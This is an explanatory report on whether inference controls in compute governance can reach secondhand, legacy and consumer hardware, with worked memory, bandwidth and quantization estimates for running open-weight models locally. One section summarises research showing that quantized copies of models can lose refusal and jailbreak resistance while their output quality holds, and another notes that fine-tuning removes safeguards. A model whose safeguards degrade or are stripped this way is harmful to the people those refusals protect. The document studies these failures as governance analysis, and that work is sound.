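# Can controls on AI inference reach used, old and consumer hardware?

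## What an inference control would have to cover

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips it runs on, the servers that house them and the companies that rent them out. Governments have aimed most of these rules at training, the long computation that produces a model. An inference control would apply to inference, which is running a finished model to get outputs. Inference needs far less hardware than training, and much of it can happen on machines that no cloud company watches, such as retired data-centre servers, resold equipment and gaming computers. Whether a control covers those machines depends on how people make and copy models, what the existing rules count and who holds the hardware.

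### Training, inference and weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that applies them to text. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the model's error in predicting the next token. During inference, the weights stay fixed, and the machine computes a reply to the user's prompt one token at a time.

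A rule of thumb gives the difference in scale. For a model with P parameters, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, put the cost of processing one token at about 2P arithmetic operations. In training, working out how to adjust the weights costs roughly another 4P, so a run over D tokens takes about 6 × P × D operations. The European Commission (2025) uses the same formula in its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. Its example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. By the same rule a 1,000-token answer from that model takes about 7.6 × 10^12, one ten-billionth of the training run. (The rule leaves out the extra work that very long prompts cause.)

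In total, inference is still a large activity. Google attributed 60% of its machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021 to inference, and Meta attributed 65% for its language model in 2022, according to older figures cited by Ellis-Mohr and colleagues. But the total is made up of very many small jobs, which can run in different buildings, under different owners and in different countries.

Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. They can see requests, refuse them and close accounts. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download as an ordinary file. Anyone who has the file can copy it, share it and run the model on a machine with no network connection, without the developer knowing. They can also remove the developer's safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means giving it a further, much shorter round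 of training.

No one can practically recall such a copy. The Commission's guidelines say that its powers over providers of general-purpose models include having a model recalled from the market. A recall can end the official download, but the provider cannot delete the copies on other people's disks because it has no connection to them. Any control on a model that is already public has to work through the machines, or through the people who sell, rent and hold them.

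### Why the rules settled on training

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives three advantages of regulating AI at the training stage. Training a leading model takes large quantities of scarce chips and energy, so a regulator can find the companies involved by tracking those resources. Scaling laws, which relate the compute and data used in training to a model's performance, let the regulator predict roughly how capable the next model will be. The cost of compliance also falls on a few large firms rather than on users. At the end of 2024, fewer than 20 organisations had developed a model with more than 10^25 operations of training compute, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). Caputo warns that these advantages weaken as developers get more of their gains from inference.

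Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, shows what a regulator of training could look for. It required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (Federal Register 2023). They also had to report large clusters, defined as machines in a single data centre, linked by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations at its theoretical peak, or about a month at 40% of peak. An inspector can hope to find a building that works on one job for a month. A standalone used server or a gaming computer falls outside the definition of a cluster, whatever model it runs.

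Even controls on training cover a growing number of models. The median projection in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 165 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10^26.

### What the legal thresholds count

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, when the computation "used for its training" exceeds 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities, and can change the threshold, according to the text on its *Article 51* page, current to July 2026. Either way, the model's provider must meet the resulting duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

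President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), but state laws use the same threshold of 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than that, including later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York adopted that definition almost word for word when it amended its own frontier AI law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

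None of these thresholds includes the compute used to run a model after release. The European count covers work done "prior to deployment", and it includes inference only when a developer uses a model to generate training data and keeps that data private. The European Commission expects the developer to count the operations used to generate every sample, including those discarded. If the model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, all 100 go into the total. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the European threshold, the revoked American one and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them attaches an obligation to inference.

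The AI Act regulates some uses of AI after release, for example in critical infrastructure. These rules depend on a system's purpose and do not let any authority see what a private machine is running.

### Objections to thresholds

The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that training compute is a poor guide to risk and is getting worse each year. Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Among models of up to 13 billion parameters, the best scores on a public leaderboard rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Training compute thresholds also don't account for the large gains developers get after training, for instance by having a model reason step by step or by choosing the best of several answers.

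Hooker's other complaints concern measurement. The rules she examined did not settle how to count operations for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token, or for a product that chains several models together. No government explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations as its threshold. The 2023 order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded that by a factor of six, though it did not look clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with one adjusted each year to the models released, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index.

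For hardware outside the cloud, the point about small models matters most. If a model with 8 billion parameters can now do what once took 176 billion, the machine a user needs has shrunk by a similar factor. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, shrinks it further.

Pistillo and Villalobos accept thresholds and look for legal loopholes in them. They find four ways to get a more capable model for less training compute:

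- fine-tuning an existing model heavily, which they would count once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute;
- reusing a trained model to teach a new one, which can cut the compute by a factor of about ten;
- growing a larger model out of a smaller trained one, which saves between 20% and 76%;
- spending more compute on each request at inference.

They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute per request substitutes for about 100 times as much training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations, well below the European threshold, could therefore perform like one trained with 10^26. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute substitutes for 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute.

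They propose converting the surplus inference into training compute and adding it to the total, though they have doubts about this. Heavy inference makes every request expensive, so developers may not often use it to stay below a threshold. And if savings in mathematics and coding are as large as they estimate, regulators would have to watch hundreds of much smaller models. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that extra inference stops helping at some point, so someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual compute might waste most of it. It also raises what seems the harder problem, which is that a threshold that included inference would depend on how someone uses a model as well as on the model itself. The calculation fails for models with open weights, because the developer cannot know how many answers another person's computer will generate before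 its owner picks one, and the owner does not report the number to anyone.

Defenders of thresholds make more modest claims than these objections suggest. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler call them one tool among many and expect capability tests to supplement them. Most of Hooker's objections don't rule out using a threshold as a first filter for deciding which developers deserve scrutiny, but a training-compute threshold doesn't restrict people who run the model afterwards.

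### Controls that could act on inference

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a seller, or a compute provider (a company that rents out computing power), to establish who its customer is. KYC proposals have often used the same compute threshold as rules on training. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that the rule in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only customers renting enough compute to train a covered model.

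Chip tracking follows the hardware, through records of who holds each chip or through location verification, which is any method of confirming where a chip is after sale. Because tracking doesn't depend on what the owner runs, it can work for any use of the chip but reveals little about that use.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in or attached to a chip that report on or limit its use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies them by feasibility. Some depend on attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity, software or state, and an outsider can check that statement.

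Much of the literature on these controls does not cover used, old and consumer hardware, partly on purpose. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes confining compute governance to specialised AI chips and limiting the effects on consumers and individuals. It also says that progress in hardware and software will weaken many such controls, since a given capability keeps getting cheaper to run. Ansari's taxonomy covers twenty inference-time mechanisms, but it bases its ratings on large commercial providers and treats models on home and local machines as a gap in coverage.

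### Legacy, secondhand and consumer hardware

Legacy hardware, one kind of uncontrolled hardware, means chips and servers one or more generations old that still work, such as Nvidia's V100 and A100. They are technically hard to control because the maker sold them before anyone required a tracking or reporting feature, and adding one later may be impossible. They are part of the installed base, which is all the chips already sold and in use when a new rule or chip feature arrives.

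Secondhand hardware is equipment of any age that its first owner has resold. It is hard to track because a manufacturer may have a record of which company bought a server but not of who bought it from that company two years later. Consumer hardware includes the gaming cards, desktops, laptops and phones sold to the public. Controlling it raises problems of scale and privacy, because a rule strict enough to matter would apply to a great many people who have nothing to do with the risk.

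The categories overlap. An A100 server from a liquidation sale is both legacy and secondhand, while the same server in its first owner's data centre is only legacy. A current chip that a failed start-up sells after six months is secondhand but may have every modern security feature. A control that addresses one category can miss the others. A feature added to new chips doesn't reach the V100, and a resale register doesn't cover a gaming card bought new for cash.

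### Three questions and five cases

A control reaches a machine if it can be used to identify the holder, observe the relevant use, or stop that use. A control may do one of these without the others, so each has to be assessed separately. A shop that records a buyer's name can identify the holder but cannot see what the buyer runs. A hosting firm can shut down a server without knowing who is behind the account. A chip that works only in an approved country could stop a use that nobody had observed.

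Five cases cover most of the range. In each of them the user runs an open-weight model, so the developer cannot intervene.

| Case | Who owns the hardware | Who else could observe or intervene |
|---|---|---|
| A firm renting current chips from a large cloud | The cloud company | The cloud company, which bills the firm and runs the data centre |
| A small hosting firm renting out older chips | The hosting firm | The hosting firm, if it has the staff and the inclination |
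| The buyer of a used eight-GPU server | The buyer | The reseller, at the moment of sale |
| A home user with one gaming card | The user | The shop, at the moment of sale |
| A state-backed group with a diverted cluster | The group, or a front company | Suppliers and shippers along the route, and possibly the chip maker |

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most AI work. A diverted cluster is one whose chips went to a declared buyer or country and then to another that export controls were supposed to exclude.

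Users in these cases will also respond differently to a control. The firm using the cloud will usually comply to keep its account. The home user and the buyer of the used server mostly have ordinary purposes and may never hear of the rule. The state-backed group will know the rule well and can spend money and engineering time on defeating it, so a feature that works in the other four cases may fail in this one, even when the chips are new enough to include it.

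## Working out which machines can run a given model

Whether a machine can run a given model depends largely on how much memory it has and how quickly its processor can read that memory. Manufacturers publish both figures, and developers publish the sizes of their open-weight models, so anyone assessing a proposed control can work out roughly which machines it would have to reach.

### Memory

The weights of a model take up this much space:

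bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits each. A model with 8 billion parameters then takes up 16 GB, and quantization to 4 bits cuts that to 4 GB.

The formula gives the minimum memory a model needs. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports peak memory for several models. By the formula, Llama-3.1-70B, with 70 billion parameters, should need 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits, but it used 148.2 GB and 53.6 GB. A buyer who relied on the formula would expect the 4-bit version to fit on a 48 GB card, but in that setup it would not.

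Some of the extra memory goes to the context, meaning the prompt and the conversation so far. The machine keeps intermediate results for every token in the context, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. In a standard design, this store (the KV cache) takes up

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, every token adds about 0.33 MB to the key-value cache. A full context of 131,072 tokens needs 43 GB, which is more than the weights need at 4 bits.

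Newer designs compress the cache heavily. vLLM's developers, who make an open-source program for running models, calculate that a 61-layer DeepSeek V4 model needs 9.62 GiB of cache for a context of a million tokens. A 61-layer model built like its predecessor, V3.2, would need 83.9 GiB. (A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB.) The saving matters most on small machines, which have little memory left after loading the weights.

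### Speed

To generate a token, the processor has to read every weight that the token uses. When it serves one user at a time, it finishes the arithmetic before the next weights arrive, so the speed of the memory sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A model with 14 billion parameters at 8 bits reads 14 GB per token. Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, has a bandwidth of about 900 GB per second, so it can generate at most 64 tokens per second. The DGX Spark, a small AI desktop that Nvidia began selling in 2025, has a bandwidth of 273 GB per second and costs about $4,000, according to *SGLang vs DwarfStar vs vLLM+DSpark*, a comparison by the software vendor Helix. That limits it to about 20 tokens per second. The Spark has 128 GB of memory and the V100 only 16 or 32 GB, but for a model that fits on both, the V100 could be three times as fast.

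Old chips are still useful for generating text because chip makers have improved arithmetic speed more than memory speed. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, does about eight times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as the older V100 but reads memory less than four times as fast. The V100 is now a poor chip for training large models, which depends heavily on arithmetic, but it is much less far behind at generating text for one user, which depends on memory speed.

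Unlike writing an answer, reading a prompt is limited by arithmetic speed, because the machine processes many tokens in each pass over the weights. Old chips do this badly, as do CPUs, the ordinary central processors in computers. In *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) estimate that KTransformers, a leading program for running large models partly on a CPU, would take around 100 seconds to read a 32,000-token prompt with DeepSeek-V3. A machine that writes at a comfortable pace can therefore still be tiresome to use with long documents.

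Speculative decoding can let a machine generate text faster than the limit set by reading the weights once per token. A small drafting model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the predictions are good, a single reading of the large model's weights produces several tokens.

### Mixture-of-experts models and offloading

In a dense model every token uses every weight, so a bigger model needs more memory and runs more slowly. A mixture-of-experts model needs as much memory as a dense model of the same size but runs faster, because each token uses only some of its weights. DeepSeek V4-Flash, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 284 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each token. Each of its 43 layers contains 256 small networks, called experts, and a router picks six of them for each token.

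*Ostinato* (Guo, 2026) gives the size of one of these experts as 13.4 MB. Each token uses six experts in each of 43 layers, which comes to about 3.5 GB. The remaining 6.5 billion or so active parameters, which every token uses, mostly take 8 bits each and add roughly 6.5 GB. The machine therefore reads about 10 GB per token, whereas for a dense model of the same file size it would read all 156 GB. With memory that delivers 87 GB per second, the mixture-of-experts model could produce up to nine tokens per second, while the dense one would need almost two seconds per token.

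The machine still has to hold the whole model, but offloading makes this much cheaper by keeping the parts that every token uses on the graphics card and most of the experts in ordinary system memory. Wang and colleagues put the cost of DDR5, the current type of system memory, at about $3 per GB, against about $30 for the high-bandwidth memory on data-centre chips.

When a token needs an expert that isn't on the card, the software can copy the expert there or let the CPU do the calculation. On Guo's workstation, the connection to the card carries 25 GB per second, while the CPU reads system memory at 87 GB per second. Copying an expert takes 0.535 milliseconds and reading it in place takes 0.154, so the CPU is faster for a single token. Copying is faster only when about 11 or more tokens in the same pass need that expert, as happens with long prompts.

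Guo's measurements are close to the formula's estimates. If the CPU handled every expert, reading 3.5 GB at 87 GB per second would take 40 milliseconds. Reading the other 6.5 GB on a gaming card, at about 1,000 GB per second, would add 6 or 7 milliseconds. Guo measured 50.2 milliseconds per token, or about 20 tokens per second, with one RTX 4090D, a 24 GB gaming card. With four cards, the time fell to 25.9 milliseconds, or 39 tokens per second. The four cards hold only about half of the experts, but Guo chose those selected most often, which account for around 90% of selections.

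Other systems fall further short of the ceiling. Wang and colleagues calculate that KTransformers, running a 4-bit DeepSeek-V3 at 16 tokens per second, used only about half of its server's nominal memory bandwidth. Their own software ran DeepSeek-R1 at 28 tokens per second at 4 bits and 21.5 at the original 8 bits, on a two-processor server with one or two RTX 5090 gaming cards. Cloud services commonly aim for at least 20 tokens per second. A server typically needs 500 GB or more of memory to run a model of that size, according to LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025).

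### How quantization works

Quantization replaces each weight with a small whole number and stores one scale for a group of weights. Suppose a group contains the weights 0.42, −0.13, 0.07 and −0.70, and a 4-bit code can hold whole numbers from −7 to 7. The software sets the scale so that the weight with the largest magnitude fits, which gives 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10. It divides each weight by the scale and rounds the result to get the code. To use the weight later, it multiplies the code by the scale. With only 2 bits, the codes are −1, 0 and 1, and the scale has to be 0.70.

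| Original weight | Weight ÷ 0.10 | 4-bit code | Restored from 4 bits | Restored from 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 4.2 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| −0.13 | −1.3 | −1 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| −0.70 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.70 | −0.70 |

At 4 bits no weight moves by more than 0.03. At 2 bits two of the four vanish and a third grows by two-thirds.

One unusually large weight can make the rest of its group inaccurate. If the last weight were −7.0, the scale would be 1.0 and the other three would all round to zero, even at 4 bits. Software therefore divides the weights into small blocks, each with its own scale, so that an outlier affects only its own block. Storing an 8-bit scale for every 32 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight, so V4-Flash's 4-bit experts take 4.25 bits per weight.

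Several methods improve on plain rounding. GPTQ adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to make up for earlier rounding errors, and AWQ protects the weights that matter most for typical inputs. Mixed precision uses more bits for the sensitive parts of a model. AtomicChat's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 GGUF*, a set of compressed copies of V4-Flash, keeps the router at 16 bits and most of the attention weights at 8, and saves space mainly by compressing the experts, which make up 96% of the model. A developer used a similar 2-bit mixture to fit V4-Flash on one 128 GB desktop, according to *DeepSeekV4-Flash hybrid quant, 1x DGX Spark*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum.

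### What quantization costs in quality

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, ran more than 800 evaluations on 76 quantized versions of models from five families. They measured how much of its score above random guessing each model kept. Their results for Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, after quantization with GPTQ show how much the size of the model matters:

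| Bits per weight | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7% | 100.1% | 100.2% | 100.1% |
| 4 | 70.8% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

At 3 bits, performance depends heavily on the quantization method. The 8-billion-parameter model kept 37.9% of its performance with plain rounding and 91.2% with SpQR, which stores outlier weights at higher precision. Performance fell more on knowledge and reasoning than on common sense. *Towards Green AI* (2026) likewise reports little loss at 8 bits and losses at 4 bits that depend on the method and the task.

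Using more bits does not guarantee a better score. In the Finnish study, Llama-3.1-70B scored 95.3% at 16 bits and 92.1% at 4 bits, but an 8-bit version scored only 65.1%. The drop seems to come from a bad match between that model and that quantization scheme, since other work finds that 8-bit quantization does almost no harm.

A model can still be usable at 2 bits if a developer simulates the rounding during further training, so that the weights adapt to it. In *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026), a 2-bit version of Qwen3-4B scored 4.8% on a set of mathematics problems after ordinary GPTQ conversion and 78.3% after such training. This training takes more compute and skill than running a conversion program, so most home users will depend on someone else publishing the trained model.

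DeepSeek trained V4-Flash's experts at 4 bits, so the official version is already small, with no loss from rounding after training. It also has less precision left to remove. AtomicChat measured how often its copies rank the same next token first as the original. They match 87% of the time for a 154.5 GB copy, 84% for a 104 GB copy (2.8 bits per expert weight) and 75% for a 70 GB copy (1.8 bits). A different token is often just as good, so these figures overstate the damage. But perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, also rises from 4.5 in the original to 4.9 in the 104 GB copy and 6.4 in the 70 GB copy.

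A quantized model can stay accurate but take longer to answer. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, found that quantized models often write longer chains of reasoning before they answer. With 4-bit GPTQ, reasoning grew by an average of 12% for a 4-billion-parameter model and about 4% for a 30-billion-parameter one. With 3-bit AWQ, it grew by 276% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. On one set of problems, a 4-bit version of the smaller model took 292 seconds, compared with 285 for the original, even though it can generate tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. The study used at most 100 questions per benchmark, so the small differences are uncertain, but the 3-bit increases are too large for the sample size to explain.

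### Quality does not show safety

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), independent researcher Sahil Kadadekar tested whether a person who checks that a compressed model still writes well can assume that it still refuses dangerous requests. Kadadekar compared 51 combinations of model and number format, covering six models from four families. The formats included seven levels of GGUF, the file type that many home users run, and 4-bit versions made with AWQ and GPTQ.

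Each combination went through the same quality tests, which measured coherence and similarity to reference answers, and through tests of refusal, truthfulness, bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards). Kadadekar labelled a combination a hidden danger if its quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points but its refusal rate fell by at least 10.

Nine combinations met that definition, and refusal fell by 12 to 68 points in them. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. The worst was Llama 3.2 1B with GPTQ, whose score on the main quality measure rose by 8.5 points while refusal fell by 68. No quality measure tracked any safety measure in the same direction across all the models.

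The GGUF formats at 5 bits and above did much better. None produced a hidden danger, and the refusal rate changed by less than 3 points. The common 4-bit GGUF format produced no hidden dangers either, although Kadadekar rejected one of its six versions for other reasons.

One language model judged the answers, and a second relabelled 11,470 of them. The two agreed on 90%, and the relabelling changed none of the hidden-danger findings. No human checked the labels, the prompts were in English, and the largest models had about 7 billion parameters. Larger models lose less quality at low precision, so they may also keep more of their refusals, but the study didn't include any. The study does show that a developer's safety tests on an original model don't automatically apply to the compressed copies people run at home. Users can lose safeguards this way without trying to, whereas removing them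 by fine-tuning takes deliberate effort.

### DeepSeek V4-Flash on a used server

Daily News' *Running DeepSeek V4-Flash 284B MoE on Budget Quad-Xeon and Dual RTX 3090* summarises one developer's account of running the full model on old equipment. The developer added two RTX 3090 gaming cards from 2020 to a used Dell PowerEdge R940, a server with four Intel Xeon processors. The machine produced 33 tokens per second for one user and up to 68 in total when serving several requests together.

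A 156 GB file for 284 billion parameters averages 156 × 8 ÷ 284 = 4.4 bits per weight, which is consistent with a model that stores its experts at 4.25 bits and other parts at 8 or more. (NVIDIA's *deepseek v4 flash 0731* lists 304 billion parameters for this release, apparently because it counts an attached module for speculative decoding. The average is still 4.4 bits if the 156 GB are binary gigabytes.) The two cards have 24 GB each, so the server's memory must hold at least 108 GB of the model, along with the operating system and any part of the context that doesn't fit on the cards.

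The speed is plausible too. Daily News attributes a 2.6-fold gain to speculative decoding, so without it the machine would produce about 13 tokens per second. At 3.5 GB of experts per token, it would read at most 45 GB per second from system memory. Four processors of this type, with six memory channels each, can theoretically read about 500 GB per second. They are much slower in practice, partly because each processor reads its own share of the memory much faster than the shares attached to the others, so the software has each processor compute the experts stored nearest to it. The software also unpacks the 4-bit and 8-bit weights for the RTX 3090, which has no circuits for arithmetic in those formats. This is a secondhand account of one machine, but Guo's more careful measurements on similar hardware include both higher and lower speeds.

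Daily News calls the setup affordable but gives no price for the server, the cards or the memory. The memory is the first thing to price, because old servers often come with little installed. Wang and colleagues put DDR5 at $3 per GB, so enough to hold the 156 GB file would cost about $470. The same capacity in high-bandwidth memory would cost about $4,700.

Prices for new equipment give an upper bound on cost. Helix puts a 4-bit version of V4-Flash at about 164 GB and says it would need four RTX 6000 Ada workstation cards. At around $6,800 each, the cards would cost about $27,000, not counting the rest of the computer. Two DGX Sparks would cost about $8,000 and have 256 GB of memory between them. Classmethod's *Tried running DeepSeek V4 Flash-0731 at 284B on two DGX Spark units* reports 76 tokens per second on such a pair. Their combined memory bandwidth of 546 GB per second would limit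 a model that reads 10 GB per token to about 55 tokens per second, so the extra speed presumably comes from speculative decoding.

Old data-centre accelerators can do slightly better. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports running the same model at 89 tokens per second for one user on four AMD MI250s, accelerators from 2021. Their combined memory bandwidth of about 13 TB per second would allow more than a thousand tokens per second. Most of that bandwidth goes unused because the chips must unpack 4-bit weights, which they can't process directly, and wait for one another after every layer.

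| Machine running V4-Flash | Graphics or shared memory | Tokens per second, one user | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090D in a workstation with 512 GB of system memory | 24 GB | 20 | Guo |
| Used Dell server with two RTX 3090s | 48 GB | 33 | Daily News |
| Four RTX 4090Ds in the same workstation | 96 GB | 39 | Guo |
| Two DGX Sparks | 256 GB | 76 | Classmethod |
| Four AMD MI250s | 512 GiB | 89 | *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* |

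The rows come from tests with different software and prompts, so only large differences between them are meaningful. All five machines generate text faster than most people read.

### Smaller machines and larger models

A home user with one gaming card and an ordinary amount of system memory can't run V4-Flash. Even the 70 GB copy exceeds the 32 GB on an RTX 5090, the most memory on any current gaming card. A 24 GB card can hold a model of about 30 billion parameters at 4 bits. In the Finnish study, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, used at most 20.5 GB, and its accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 94.1%.

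System memory could change that. Guo's single-card result came from a workstation with two server processors, but its memory delivered 87 GB per second, which is close to the theoretical bandwidth of two channels of DDR5 in a new desktop. A gaming computer with 192 GB of system memory may therefore run V4-Flash at a usable speed. Graphics card sales records wouldn't distinguish its owner from other gamers.

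At the bottom of the range, point.free's *A 10 year old Xeon is all you need* describes a recycled server with a single eight-core processor from 2016, 128 GB of slow memory and no graphics card. Its owner runs a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 25 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active, and says it generates text at reading speed. At roughly 8 bits per weight, the server must read about 4 GB from memory for each token. If the memory delivers 50 GB per second, the server can generate at most about 13 tokens per second before any gain from speculative decoding. The 104 GB copy of V4-Flash would barely fit in this machine with a short context, but it would require reading around 9 GB per token, which by the same calculation limits it to five or six tokens per second.

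The largest open models still need far more memory. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token. At 4.4 bits per weight, its file would be about 880 GB, and vLLM's example setup runs it on eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. A used server with eight A100s has at most 640 GB of GPU memory, which is enough to hold several copies of V4-Flash but too little for V4-Pro without offloading. With offloading, the server would have to read at least 27 GB for each token, mostly from slower memory.

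"Flash" models are growing as well. The successor to V4-Flash has 552 billion parameters plus another 196 billion in a lookup table, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that the new model reduces deployment costs. Costs can fall for a company serving many users even if the model is harder to run at home. Guo needed 335 GB for the new model, even with many of the experts at 2 or 3 bits. Some machines that run the July model will not run its successor, but they will keep running the July model for as long as they work.

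The cost of a machine that can run a leading open model has changed quickly. In January 2025 Matthew Carrigan, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, published a $6,000 parts list for running DeepSeek-R1, then the leading open reasoning model. PC Gamer's *Today I learned I can run my very own DeepSeek R1 chatbot* describes the machine, which had two AMD server processors, 768 GB of memory and no graphics card. It ran the full model at 8 bits and produced 6 to 8 tokens per second. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so the machine had to read about 37 GB from memory for each one, and 24 channels of standard DDR5 allow at most about 25 tokens per second. By 2026 Wang and colleagues had reached 21.5 tokens per second with the same model and precision, using newer processors, better software and one or two gaming cards. Memory accounted for $3,400 of the price of Carrigan's machine.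 If memory prices tripled, the same machine would cost $12,800, so a build price from one year is a poor guide to the next.

### Common errors

Carrigan described his model as "the actual model, no distillations" because many people were confusing R1 with its distilled versions. A distilled model is a small model that developers train on the answers of a large one. DeepSeek released several alongside R1, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion. The smallest runs on a phone, but it is a different and much weaker model. A quantized copy of R1 has all 671 billion parameters at lower precision. An official who hears that "R1 runs on a laptop" should ask how many parameters that version has, because the estimate of how many machines a control must reach depends on it.

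Estimates also go wrong when they count only the weights. On the ten-year-old Xeon, Gemma 4's weights take up about 25 GB, but the software sets aside another 56 GB for a context of 262,000 tokens. A 32 GB computer is enough for short conversations, but agents need more memory because they keep the results of each step of a task in the context. In Guo's coding sessions, the context grew to as much as 73,000 tokens. A longer context also slows the model, because the machine has to read the stored context as well as the weights.

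The last common mistake is to treat a machine's speed with one user as its total capacity. A machine that holds the whole model in fast memory can serve many users each time it reads the weights. The four MI250s produced 89 tokens per second with one user and 1,327 with 64 users, or about 21 for each user. A small hosting firm with such a server can therefore produce about 15 times as much output as the one-user figure suggests.

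Offloading reduces that gain. Wang and colleagues point out that different users' tokens need different experts, so each extra request makes the CPU read more from slow memory. The Dell server only doubled its output, from 33 tokens per second to 68. Running many requests at once can also cause tasks to fail. *AgBench* (2026) tested agents on 60 tasks using an RTX 5090. In what appears to be the local-only setup, the agents completed 35 tasks when they ran one at a time and 12 when eight ran at once, though the number completed per hour still rose from 2.1 to 4.6.

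## Judging what a locally run model can do

Whether a control needs to reach a machine depends on what the model on it can do. People usually judge this by how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, but they often confuse two lags. The open-weight lag is the time since closed models first performed as well as the best open-weight model, however large that model is. The single-card lag is the same measure for the best model that fits on one consumer graphics card. Applying the open-weight lag to a home computer overestimates what the computer can do, because the best open-weight models can need more than a terabyte of memory.

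### The open-weight lag

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 the group found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months and 7 points.

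*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag on a single day, using a different index. It compared each open model with the first closed model on public sale to have matched or beaten its score. On 3 December 2026 the highest-scoring open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from Anthropic, had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier.

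When Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so any measurement of it depends heavily on the date. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, new open models would trail by about six months instead of three. Everyone who had downloaded K3.1 Pro would still have it, however.

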